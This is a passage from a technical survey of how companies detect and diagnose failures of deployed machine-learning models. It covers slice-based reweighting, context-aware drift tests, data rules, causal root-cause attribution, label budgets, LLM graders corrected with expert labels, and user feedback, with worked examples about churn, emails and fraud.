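Suppose matching gives the rival's campaign a probability of 80%, and every other explanation is harmless. If the marketer is 90% sure that such a campaign changes how customers behave, the probability of concept drift is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If only 30% of such campaigns have this effect, the correct probability is 24%. The live features would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not reveal the marketer's mistake. For example, young customers might visit the shop less while they try the rival's products, but then leave no more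 often than before.

Retrospective analysis gives this belief a better basis, because labels show how the model's performance changed after earlier events of the same kind. Experts can also make their belief easier to check by predicting outcomes as well as features. The 2025 survey describes this more general way of modelling events as P(X, Y|L), where L is the event. A marketer might predict that 30% of customers under 25 with five recent visits will leave after the rival's campaign, instead of the usual 10%. Once the first churn labels arrive, a month or more later, the engineer can compare them with this prediction and correct the scenario.

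## Recording expert knowledge as slices, rules and causal maps

A scenario describes a single event, so it helps only if that event happens. Experts also have knowledge that applies to many events, and they can record it without predicting any of them. They can use slices to mark groups of customers who behave differently from the rest, rules to list impossible values, and causal maps to show which variables influence others.

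### Reweighting over slices

Importance weighting gives more weight to the kinds of reference cases that have become more common, but it works badly when the data have many features. Suppose a shop updates its app, and its churn model uses the app's version number as a feature. No reference customer used the new version, so every reference customer gets a weight of zero and the estimate is useless. Someone who knew that the version has no effect on whether customers leave could have set the software to ignore it.

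Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, let users pass on such knowledge by naming the slices whose share of the data may change. For each slice, a user writes a slicing function, a short piece of code that decides whether a case belongs to it. In the shop, one function might pick out customers with no recent visits, and another those who came through a discount website. The software then computes the weights from the slices instead of the features:

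w(x) = P_live(g(x)) / P_ref(g(x)),

where g(x) lists the slices that case x belongs to. The earlier calculation with active and inactive customers was a weighting of this kind with a single slice.

Slicing functions make mistakes. For example, a function that finds comments about men by searching for "man", "men" and "male" will miss some of those comments. Users can therefore state how reliable they think each function is and which slices depend on each other. The software then adjusts the weights.

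Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on images and text. In one test, a model classified photographs of faces as male or female, and the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. The model was right about 97.5% of the sharp photographs and 91% of the blurry ones, so its accuracy fell to 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 91% ≈ 95.6%. With blurriness as the only slice, Mandoline's accuracy estimates were off by 0.16 percentage points on average. The table compares its errors with those of two alternatives: assuming no change, and weighting by all features with a domain classifier.

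| Live data | Slices | No change | All features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with more blurry photographs | Blurry or not | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Online comments, with a different mix of groups mentioned | Eight groups, such as women | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs from new kinds of text | The model's predictions and its uncertainty | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

These results are weak evidence for the value of experts. The researchers had created the changes in the photographs and comments, so they knew which slices to use. On the comments, weighting by all features did even better. The slices for the sentence pairs came from the model's output and needed no domain knowledge.

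The choice of slices made a large difference in a harder test, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the live data, the second sentence of each pair reused words from the first, but the reference data contained only a few such pairs. With one slice for word reuse, the average error was 16.9 points. Chen and colleagues reduced it to 5.9 by adding slices for signs that the second sentence does not follow, for sentence structure and for the model's uncertainty. Adding the output of an automatic domain classifier as another slice reduced it to 0.6. A company can therefore combine an expert's slices with automatic weighting.

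The estimate goes wrong if something changes that the slices do not cover. Suppose a shop's model is right about 68% of active customers who came through a discount website and 98% of other active customers. If discount customers are 10% of the active group, the model's accuracy for that group is 95%. This month they are half of the group, and the accuracy falls to 83%. If the marketer has defined slices only by activity, the software still uses 95% and estimates an overall accuracy of 81%, as in the earlier example, when the true figure is about 74%. A slice for discount customers would correct this, but only if the shop records where its customers come from.

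Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, and this limit increases with the size of such uncovered changes. They also assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, so no choice of slices can reveal that a rival has changed how customers with the same features behave.

Mandoline produces an estimate for the live data as a whole. *Who Experiences Large Model Decay and Why?* (2025) notes that some subgroups may suffer a large loss in performance while others suffer none. It argues that existing methods either explain the average loss or find the affected subgroups without explaining their loss, and it proposes a method that finds these subgroups and explains their loss.

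### Allowing for a known context

Experts can also help prevent unnecessary alerts. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies images taken by day and by night. A drift test that compares one night's images with all the reference images will raise an alert every night. Engineers often respond by making the test less sensitive, but then they miss changes that matter.

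Cobb and Van Looveren instead let practitioners name a context C that is free to change, such as the time of day, the weather or the mix of known subgroups. Their test checks whether P(X|C) has changed, rather than P(X) as in an ordinary drift test. If the context is the time of day, a night with only wolves and owls in the images causes no alert, but an owl in the daytime may.

In an invented example, a shop monitors page visits and names age as the context.

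| Period | Share of customers under 25 | Mean visits, under 25 | Mean visits, older | Mean visits, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 6 | 3 | 3.9 |
| The shop's own campaign | 60% | 6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| The rival's campaign | 30% | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Holiday week | 30% | 4 | 2 | 2.6 |

With enough data, an ordinary test raises an alert in all three later periods. The test with age as its context raises no alert for the shop's own campaign, because customers of each age visit as often as before, but it still raises one for the rival's campaign and one for the holiday week. The marketer can remove the holiday alert by adding holidays to the context, provided the reference data include an earlier holiday week.

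An engineer could handle day and night by comparing night images only with other night images. Many contexts have no such clear groups, so Cobb and Van Looveren use a more general procedure:

1. Set aside some of the live contexts, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each one, compare the reference and live cases that have similar contexts, using a weighted form of maximum mean discrepancy.
3. Average the results. Contexts that are common in the live data count most.
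4. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a case is a live one.
5. Use these probabilities to relabel the cases at random as reference or live, many times, and recompute the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that exceed the real one.

The random relabelling shows how large the average would be if only the context had changed.

On simulated data, this test raised false alerts at the intended rate when the mix of contexts changed, while even a slight change in the mix made ordinary tests unreliable. It also detected real changes better than an ordinary test applied to a subsample of the reference data chosen to match the live contexts. Another experiment used photographs from six broad classes, with the model's prediction as the context. The new test outperformed an ordinary one when one or two classes had changed and matched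 it when three or more had. Cobb and Van Looveren, who worked at the software company Seldon Technologies, made the test available in the open-source library alibi-detect. Their experiments did not include a model in live use.

A change that experts allow can still lower the model's accuracy. When the share of inactive customers doubled in the earlier example, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% although each group behaved as before. A test with activity as its context would not raise an alert. The company can detect such a drop by also estimating accuracy over the same groups, as Mandoline does.

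The test also needs reference cases for every context in the live data, so it does not work for a shop's first month in a new country. Like other drift tests, it can miss concept drift if it monitors only features. Cobb and Van Looveren note that practitioners could test for concept drift directly by monitoring outcomes with the features as the context, but this requires labels.

### Rules and the events that break them

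A rule specifies what the data should look like, so software can check the data against it without comparing two datasets. Leest and colleagues call such rules assertions. Assertions can apply to features, like the age limits from the focus groups, or to predictions, like the expected positive rate of about 5%.

A schema collects the rules for a whole table, including its columns, the type of value in each and how many values may be missing. Some rules connect columns, such as a rule that every postcode must belong to one country. Tools such as TensorFlow Data Validation can draft a schema from past data for an engineer to review. The review matters because the draft reflects only that data. If all past customers lived in Belgium or the Netherlands, the draft may allow only those two countries, but a marketer may know that the shop opens in France in May.

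Suppose a churn model normally flags 5% of a shop's 10,000 customers, and the shop has set a rule that this share should stay between 4% and 6%. The table shows three events that could follow.

| Event | Customers flagged | Is the rule broken? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed join sets the visits of 2,000 customers to zero, and the model flags all of them | 2,400 of 10,000 (24%) | Yes | The data |
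| A yearly sale brings 2,000 new customers, and the model flags 15% of them | 800 of 12,000 (6.7%) | Yes | Perhaps nothing |
| A faulty join gives each customer somebody else's visits | About 500 of 10,000 (5%) | No | Nearly every prediction |

The rule catches the failed join on the first day, without any labels. But the sale also triggers an alarm, although the new customers are real and the model may be right about them. Raising the upper limit to 8% would prevent this false alarm but let smaller faults go undetected. The shop could instead relax the rule during the sale, if someone tells the engineers the dates.

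Whoever sets the limits must also consider the number of cases. If the shop had only 1,000 customers, chance alone would push the share outside 4% to 6% about one week in eight, even if the true rate were exactly 5%.

Rules are easier to write than scenarios or maps. In their survey of context in monitoring, Leest and colleagues mention a rule that raises an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. But they say engineers often document such rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams cannot reuse them.

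### Attributing a change to a mechanism

A broken rule leaves the cause open, as a drift alert does. To narrow it down, an engineer needs to know how the quantities in a system depend on each other. A causal map shows this with arrows that run from each cause to its direct effects. A mechanism is the way a quantity depends on its direct causes, written P(X_j | PA_j), where PA_j stands for the direct causes of X_j. Multiplying all the mechanisms gives the joint distribution:

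P(X_1, …, X_n) = Π P(X_j | PA_j).

For example, if age influences page visits, then P(age, visits) = P(age) · P(visits | age), so a change in page visits must come from a change in the mix of ages, in how often customers of a given age visit, or both.

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) measures each mechanism's contribution to a change in distribution by swapping old mechanisms for new ones. Suppose the shop's and the rival's campaigns happen in the same week. Customers under 25 rise from 30% to 60% of all customers, and their mean visits fall from 6 to 4. Older customers still average 3 visits.

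| Mechanisms taken from this week | Mean visits |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| Mix of ages | 4.8 |
| Visits at each age | 3.3 |
| Both | 3.6 |

Mean visits have fallen by only 0.3, which a drift test might miss. The swaps reveal two larger effects in opposite directions. The new mix of ages adds 0.9 visits if it goes first and 0.3 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is +0.6. The change in visits at each age subtracts 0.6 or 1.2, so its Shapley value is −0.9. The two values add up to the total change of −0.3. For n mechanisms, the contribution of mechanism j is

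φ_j = Σ [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|)).

The sum runs over every set T of other mechanisms, v(T) is the result when only the mechanisms in T are new, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as T.

Two samples always differ a little by chance, so this calculation would attribute some of the change to mechanisms that stayed the same. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each quantity still depends on the period after accounting for its direct causes. If it does not, they set its mechanism's contribution to zero.

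They tested the method on simulated systems of two to five variables with linear relations, and gave the software the correct causal map. The estimated contributions were close to the true ones with linear regression, but with gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible kind of model, the errors grew with the size of the change.

They also applied it to the income gap between men and women in 1994 US census data. An algorithm found links between education, occupation and income, and the researchers used domain knowledge to decide the causal direction of those links. The method attributed the gap mainly to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. The true contributions are unknown, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

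Experts therefore have to supply the arrows in the causal map, and Budhathoki and colleagues left open how much a wrong arrow distorts the result. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still lists a correct map as a condition of the method, and *CausalShift* (2026) argues that practitioners rarely have a fully specified map.

### Attributing a loss of accuracy

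A mechanism can change a lot without affecting the model's performance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, therefore measure how swapping old mechanisms for new ones changes that performance, with the outcome as another variable on the map. For each combination of old and new mechanisms, they weight the reference cases to resemble data from that combination and compute the model's average loss. They then use Shapley values to divide the total change in performance among the mechanisms.

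They assume that the map is correct, that the data include every variable on it, and that no mechanism produces kinds of cases that are absent from the reference data. They also need labels from both periods, so the method is better suited to explaining a failure afterwards than to responding to an alert.

Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show why data cannot replace the map. A model predicts Y as φ·X. In one version of the example, Y has mean μ and causes X, with X = Y + noise. In the other, X has mean μ and causes Y, with Y = X + noise. If the mean of the cause moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's average squared error changes by

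(1 − φ)² · (μ₂² − μ₁²)

in both versions. With φ = 0.5 and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1. In the first version, all of this rise belongs to the mechanism of Y, and in the second, to that of X.

The direction of cause can also be unclear with churn. Customers might leave because they have lost the habit of visiting, or they might stop visiting because they have already decided to leave. A marketer who talks to departing customers can help decide which way the arrow points. However, if the data include neither satisfaction nor another common cause of missed visits and churn, Zhang and colleagues' assumptions fail whichever way it points.

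### From an alert to a team

These methods don't specify what the map should include. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes ML System Maps, which cover both a company's software and the world around it. The maps have three types of variable.

| Variable | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data variable | The output of a processing step | The activity feature, or the churn score |
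| Modulator variable | A condition that affects how a step works | The model's version, or how recently a table was updated |
| Random variable | A real-world quantity that the system observes only indirectly | How active customers really are |

In a causal map, real activity and recorded activity are separate variables, with an arrow from the first to the second. The activity feature is a reliable stand-in for real activity only while the data are sound. An arrow can also run from the system to the world. For example, a decision to contact a customer leads to the customer receiving an offer if delivery succeeds.

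Leest and colleagues organise the map into three kinds of view. The ML System View shows only the final output of each subsystem, to help engineers find the responsible team. Each Subsystem View shows the steps and conditions inside one subsystem, to help locate the faulty component. The Environment View shows the random variables, to help find a cause outside the system.

In their example, a company tries to keep customers by sending them offers. One model estimates each customer's churn risk, and an outreach application uses the estimates to choose whom to contact. A second model ranks the promotions for those customers. An alert reports that these rankings have shifted.

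The engineer starts with the ML System View and uses an attribution method, such as swapping mechanisms, to see which variable accounts for most of the shift. If the outreach decisions do, the cause is in the outreach application. The retention team may have changed its policy, so the ranking model now receives a different kind of customer. If the activity features do, the cause is either in the data pipeline or outside the company.

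In that case, the engineer opens the view of the data pipeline. If the shift comes from a modulator variable for parsing errors, the engineer has found the root cause and can stop. If it comes from an intermediate data variable but not from a modulator, the map has narrowed the search to one component, which somebody has to investigate by hand. If it comes from the first variable in the pipeline, the daily activity counts, the engineer turns to the Environment View.

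The shift may come from a known outside influence, such as a fall in service quality. Someone then has to judge whether the problem will pass or the model needs retraining. If the shift is traced to customers' activity but not to any of the causes the map lists for that activity, the result is "Cannot Determine". The cause could be an internal fault that the earlier steps missed or an outside influence missing from the map.

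### What the map leaves undecided

The rival's campaign would produce this last result unless the map included competitors' advertising and the company collected data on it. A map can also mislead when the data on internal faults is incomplete. If a join fails without leaving a record in a week when the service is also slow, the engineer may rule out an internal fault and blame the slow service for the whole fall in recorded activity.

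Leest and colleagues acknowledge that noise or several simultaneous causes may prevent the attribution from pointing clearly to one variable. They suggest that engineers then investigate several possible causes in parallel. Engineers can also add outcomes to the map to attribute a loss of performance, but only once they have labels.

Software can draw part of the causal map. Each processing step turns some data into other data, so researchers have proposed treating a diagram of the data flow as a causal map. Paleyes and Lawrence (2023) describe their demonstration in *Causal fault localisation in dataflow systems* as the first practical validation of this idea. No such diagram exists for the outside world, so a marketer's time is best spent on the Environment View.

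Even the internal part would take a lot of work. To swap mechanisms as in the example, a company must be able to trace individual cases from raw data to final decisions, across systems that run on different schedules. According to Leest and colleagues, current tools often cover only the data pipeline and follow whole tables or columns, and tracing individual cases remains an open problem. Where it isn't feasible, they suggest recording summary statistics at each step and checking them for anomalies. Several teams would also have to keep the map up to date, but the researchers expect this to be worth the effort because teams would resolve incidents faster.

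They have not tested these expectations. The 2025 paper is a proposal without experiments, and its research agenda includes trials on simulated systems, case studies in companies and a comparison of attribution methods. Causal models have been used in industry for a related purpose. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) report a case study on using them to decide what machine learning software must do, in *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software*.

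*Explaining Shifts in Machine Learning Systems with Causal Maps*, a six-page paper by the four researchers who developed ML System Maps, appeared at CAIN 2026, a conference on AI engineering. Later that year, in their paper on tests that replay pipeline faults, Leest and colleagues described this work as a "conceptual notation", which suggests that the maps have not yet been tried in a working system.

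## Asking experts and users while the model runs

Scenarios, slices, rules and causal maps contain only what someone thought of before a failure, so some researchers want companies to consult people as cases arise.

In 2019, few hospitals would have listed a new virus among the events that could harm their models. The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients came to hospital, and a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could not adapt. Staff had to switch it off, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*. Doctors on the wards could see that their patients had changed without running a drift test.

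Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that clinicians are generally the ones who have to notice and report such problems. The paper describes 14 kinds of shift, which Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* groups into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. A hospital can prepare for some shifts, such as a new X-ray scanner or a new set of diagnostic codes, but not all.

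People can also answer questions at run time that they would struggle to answer in advance. The marketer would have to estimate before the rival's campaign how far page visits will fall, but once the campaign is running only has to say whether a rival is advertising. If an expert can say what the correct prediction was, that answer is a label, which gives evidence about P(Y|X) that no test of the inputs can provide.

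*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the value of early labels. In its simulation, a classifier got worse while tests found no significant shift in its most important features. A monitor that received labels without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps later, with each step representing about 1.7 days.

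This works only if somebody is available and knows the answer. A fraud analyst can phone a customer about a payment, and a radiologist can look at a scan again. For churn, experts can answer questions about events, but the labels are still not available until the outcomes are known.

### How many labels it takes to notice a drop

Suppose the shop has a second model, which sorts customers' emails into complaints and other messages. Customer service staff can label an email by reading it. The model classified 90% of the reference emails correctly, and an engineer wants to know whether it is still that accurate.

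The staff label n emails chosen at random, and the model turns out to be right about a share p̂ of them. Then p̂ is the estimated accuracy, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 100 labels and 85 correct predictions, the interval runs from 78% to 92%. The accuracy may have fallen by as many as 12 points or not at all, so the engineer needs more labels.

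How many depends on the size of the drop. Let p₀ be the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the engineer needs about

n = [(1.64·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

labels. For a drop from 90% to 85%, the expression in square brackets is (1.64 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.357)/0.05 ≈ 15.8, so n is about 250.

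| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 88% | about 1,500 |

At one email a minute, the staff could label enough emails in about four hours to detect the 5-point drop, but labeling enough to detect the 2-point drop would take one person three working days.

These figures rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it and gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the accepted risk that the true accuracy is below the estimate by more than the margin. A margin of 5 points with δ = 0.05 requires about 600 labels.

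Checking every week also makes false alarms more likely. If each weekly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all checks at once, with one fixed risk of error. The engineer can then look at the results at any time, but the bounds are wider than those of a single test. They usually apply to the average since monitoring began, so a long good period delays the alarm when the model gets worse. Averaging over only the recent weeks makes the monitor more sensitive again.

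### When to ask and which cases to choose

Labelling 250 emails every week is wasteful if little changes. *MLDemon* (2021), by Ginart and colleagues, proposes a monitor that uses unlabelled data to decide when to ask experts for labels. It combines these labels with the unlabelled data to keep a running estimate of the model's accuracy. Between batches of labels, any such estimate becomes less certain, because the accuracy may have changed. If accuracy can change by at most Δ per day, then after t days

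|current accuracy − estimate| ≤ margin when the labels arrived + Δ·t.

For example, with Δ = 0.2 points, an estimate of 90% ± 4 points becomes 90% ± 8 points after 20 days. When the unlabelled data look stable, the monitor can wait longer before requesting the next batch.

The limit Δ makes sense only if accuracy changes gradually, but a failed join can ruin a model's accuracy overnight. And if concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, nothing triggers an early query.

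Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, concentrate on which cases to label. Two of the four work at the telecommunications company Ericsson. They report that experts prefer to label several cases in one sitting, when it suits them, and to pick cases that take little effort. Their method, CDSeer, works as follows:

1. Group the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar cases.
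2. Ask an expert to label one case from each cluster. The expert can skip a case or swap it for another from the same cluster.
3. Keep the 15 most recent labels and spread them to the unlabelled cases nearby.
4. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. Compare the predictions of the inspector and the deployed model on new cases, and raise an alarm when they disagree much more often than before.

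If the same features now lead to different outcomes, the new labels change the inspector, and the two models' predictions start to differ. CDSeer can therefore detect concept drift even when the features themselves have not drifted. Ericsson's own data on network congestion had this kind of drift, because equipment upgrades had changed how delay and stability related to congestion.

The table compares CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier method that also requests labels for some of the cases.

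| Data | Cases labelled (ECHO / CDSeer) | Alarms that were right (ECHO / CDSeer) | Drifts found (ECHO / CDSeer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network congestion at Ericsson | 48% / 0.6% | 14% / 71% | 100% / 100% |
| Electricity prices | 49% / 0.6% | 11% / 30% | 82% / 73% |
| Rainfall | 100% / 0.6% | 7% / 15% | 100% / 80% |
| Failures of computing jobs at Google | 92% / 0.8% | 1% / 18% | 75% / 36% |

In a month of Ericsson's data, ECHO made 22,459 separate requests for labels and CDSeer made 80. An expert could realistically handle 80.

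The other three rows are harder to interpret because nobody knows when the real drifts happened. Pham and colleagues instead judged CDSeer against the alarms of a detector with access to every label. By that standard, CDSeer raised between two and six false alarms for each true one, though some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

CDSeer also does not estimate accuracy. Its labels are not a random sample, because it asks for one label per cluster, whether the cluster has 20 emails or 500. To estimate accuracy from these labels, an engineer would at least have to weight each one by the size of its cluster.

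### Combining experts with automated graders

Asking experts for labels works well for language-model systems, because an expert can often judge an answer by reading it. But one expert review in healthcare, law or finance commonly costs several dollars, according to Merad and colleagues. An automated grader, a language model that judges another system's outputs, costs cents per verdict. Graders make systematic errors, however, so a company cannot rely on a simple count of their verdicts.

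Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert labels to correct many grader verdicts. Let f(x) be the grader's verdict on output x, and y the expert's, with 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. If the grader has judged N outputs, and both the grader and an expert have judged another n, the estimated share of bad answers is

(1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)).

The first term is the grader's own estimate, and the second is its average error on the outputs that experts also checked. Suppose a grader marks 12% of 10,000 chatbot answers as bad. On another 200 answers, chosen at random, the grader marks 11% as bad and the experts mark 18%. The corrected estimate is 12% + (18% − 11%) = 19%.

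The correction removes the grader's bias, but not its noise. What matters for precision is ρ, the correlation between the verdicts of the grader and the experts. If the software gives the grader's verdicts the best possible weight, n expert labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ² · N/(n + N))

labels without a grader.

Merad and colleagues tested this on 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had already labelled as safe or risky. The experts labelled 52.5% of them risky, and the grader about 65.5%. The correlation between the expert labels and the grader's verdicts was 0.59. By the formula, 100 expert labels combined with grader verdicts on the other 468 conversations are equivalent to 140 expert labels alone. In the experiments, the three variants of the method were equivalent to between 143 and 157.

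More verdicts from the same grader would barely help, since the formula gives only 153 labels even with an unlimited number of verdicts. A better grader would help more. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, 500 expert labels and 1,000 automatic verdicts were together worth about 1,100 expert labels.

Adding automatic labels to true ones sometimes speeds up detection only a little. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a question-answering language model with one true label and 15 automatic ones per time step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error passed the allowed level at step 280. Using only true labels, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding the automatic labels moved the alarm to about step 500, or to step 450 with the strongest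 automatic grader. Most of the delay remained, partly because the monitor averaged over all earlier steps.

The correction works only if the expert labels and the grader verdicts come from the same population. A company that reuses last month's labels assumes the grader makes the same errors on this month's outputs. Merad and colleagues consider this the assumption practitioners break most often. The method also treats the expert's verdict as correct, although experts disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

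Some errors are also hard for an expert to see. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 notes that software had drafted by listening to visits. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, and in 5.3% they found an error that could seriously harm a patient if left uncorrected. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of such tools, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A reviewer who was not at the visit might miss more of them, and the corrected estimate would then miss them too.

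### Asking what kind of change it is

An expert can also answer a question about a change as a whole. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift*, observe that users often know what has changed in their own lives. In their example, an assistant on Ann's phone predicts whom she is with. It stores a hierarchy in which Dave is one of Ann's bosses. Then Ann is promoted, and Dave becomes her subordinate.

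The assistant's data might look much the same if Dave had moved to another office instead of being promoted. In that case, the assistant should forget its old examples of Dave, whereas after the promotion it should keep them and also use them as examples of a subordinate. Software that picks the wrong response will make systematic errors and may need many new examples to recover.

TRCKD, a method by Bontempelli and colleagues, compares recent and earlier examples of each concept using maximum mean discrepancy. If they differ enough, it shows Ann the hierarchy with "Dave", "Boss" and "Subordinate" highlighted, and can also show a few examples of what changed. Ann corrects the diagram by removing highlights and adding or deleting arrows. TRCKD then updates its examples to match.

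The tests of TRCKD used artificial objects, handwritten characters and newsgroup posts. TRCKD queried the user an average of about 1.5 times per run. In tests with four changes in a row, its F1 score was up to 10 points higher than that of automatic methods on the artificial objects, and up to 5 points higher on the characters. However, the users were simulated and always answered correctly. When the drift test missed a change, TRCKD did not query the user and so gained no benefit.

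Making the test more sensitive is not an easy remedy, because it can cause alert fatigue. The researchers tried another test that detected three or four times as many changes, but many of them were false. They rejected it because users who get too many questions soon lose interest.

An engineer could ask the marketer a similar question. The engineer might write that customers under 25 now visit four times a week instead of six, that older customers visit as often as before, and that the page-visit table loaded in full. The marketer could then name the rival's campaign without having written a scenario for it. But the marketer has to infer why thousands of strangers changed their habits, whereas Ann is reporting on her own life. The marketer may know of three events that week and have to guess which one mattered.

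### Reports from people who use the outputs

Clinicians, analysts and customers may notice failures that trigger no alert. In the 2025 focus groups, engineers often received such reports as phone calls or messages. Some hospitals have more formal channels. A survey of US hospitals, cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, found that 58.1% monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for such monitoring.

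A good report includes details that engineers can use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a short form for clinicians who use AI on medical images. They state whether they agree with the output, give a corrected label, explain any uncertainty, flag poor image quality and record what they did next. The platform also logs the input, the output and the model version, so engineers can look for patterns in the disputed cases. If clinicians flagged poor image quality in most of them, the scanner is a more likely cause than the patients. Engineers can also add the corrected labels to the training data, which is one of the updates in the taxonomy by Chen, Bhatt and colleagues.

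However, every extra field in a feedback form takes time to fill in. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to give feedback immediately, inside the software they already use. The study suggests letting them confirm or reject an output with one click and making comments optional. For biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends recording whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion, and why. It also recommends deciding in advance which findings, such as a rise in missed cancers, should trigger action.

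Little evidence exists yet on how well such programmes work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a hospital system that combines clinicians' feedback with controlled experiments and technical monitoring. It concludes that hospitals cannot leave quality monitoring to later audits or "user complaints alone".

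### Cases that nobody checked

Few users give feedback on a model's answers. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, users could rate 815 answers from a language model but rated only 47 (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. Thirteen of the 18 written comments came with negative ratings.

The 22 negative ratings are 47% of all ratings but 2.7% of all answers. The share of answers that users disliked could be anywhere from 2.7%, if they were satisfied with every answer they did not rate, to 97%, if they disliked all of those answers. The ratings alone cannot narrow this range. Complaints can also fall because users have grown tired of complaining, even if the model has not improved.

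Complaints still help identify what kinds of errors occur. To learn how common they are, a hospital can pick 100 answers at random and ask clinicians to rate all of them. Under the protocol of *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician checks every AI-written discharge document for seven types of error. This removes the bias from selective reporting, but few organisations could keep it up for long.

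Volunteers are another source of bias. The physicians who reviewed the 356 notes had signed up early to use the software, so they may have judged it differently from colleagues who had not. A hospital can reduce this problem by assigning reviews to randomly chosen staff.

A similar bias arises when experts check only the cases that a model flags. Suppose a bank's model blocks 1,000 of 100,000 payments, and fraud analysts find that 600 of the blocked payments were fraudulent. They now know that 40% of the blocks were mistakes, but not how many frauds the model missed. If the bank retrains the model on these cases alone, it will learn nothing from the frauds it missed.

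Analysts can remedy this by also checking some unflagged cases. If they examine 1,000 random payments from the 99,000 that the model let through and find three frauds, the model probably missed about 297. It therefore caught about 600 of 897 frauds, or 67%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three cases. The 95% interval for the missed frauds runs from about 60 to 870, so the model may have caught anywhere from 41% to 91%.

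The bank can usually get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by concentrating on payments with scores just below the threshold, where missed frauds are more likely. Each fraud the analysts find then counts 1/π times, where π is the probability that they would check that payment. If they check one in eight of the payments just below the threshold and one in 190 of the rest, a missed fraud in the first group counts as eight and one in the second as 190. Merad and colleagues point out that the estimate stays valid even if the scores are a poor guide to where the errors are, because the bank knows the probabilities it used. But every payment must have some chance of a check, including those the model scores as perfectly safe.

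## Can changes in the inputs show that a model has failed?

To infer from a model's inputs that it has failed, software must make an assumption about what has changed, and the inputs cannot confirm that assumption. If the inputs alone were enough, a company would rarely need experts to detect failures.

### Same inputs, different accuracy

A model f makes one prediction, f(x), for each kind of case x, so its accuracy on live data is

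accuracy = Σ P_live(x) · P_live(Y = f(x) | x).

Unlabelled data show how common each kind of case is, but they contain no information about how likely the model's prediction for such a case is to be right. If that likelihood can take any value, the accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%, however many inputs the company collects.

The impossibility result of Garg and colleagues, mentioned earlier, generalizes this. An engineer who knows the reference distribution P(X, Y) and the live distribution P(X) exactly can work out any given classifier's live accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the change allow only one P(Y|X) for the live data. In general, finding a model's accuracy on the live data is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for that data.

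With two outcomes, the reason is easy to see. Let p(x) and q(x) be two candidates for the share of customers of kind x who leave, both compatible with everything the engineer knows. Take a classifier that predicts "leaves" wherever p(x) is larger than q(x), and "stays" everywhere else. Its accuracy is higher if p is true than if q is true, and the difference is

Σ P_live(x) · |p(x) − q(x)|.

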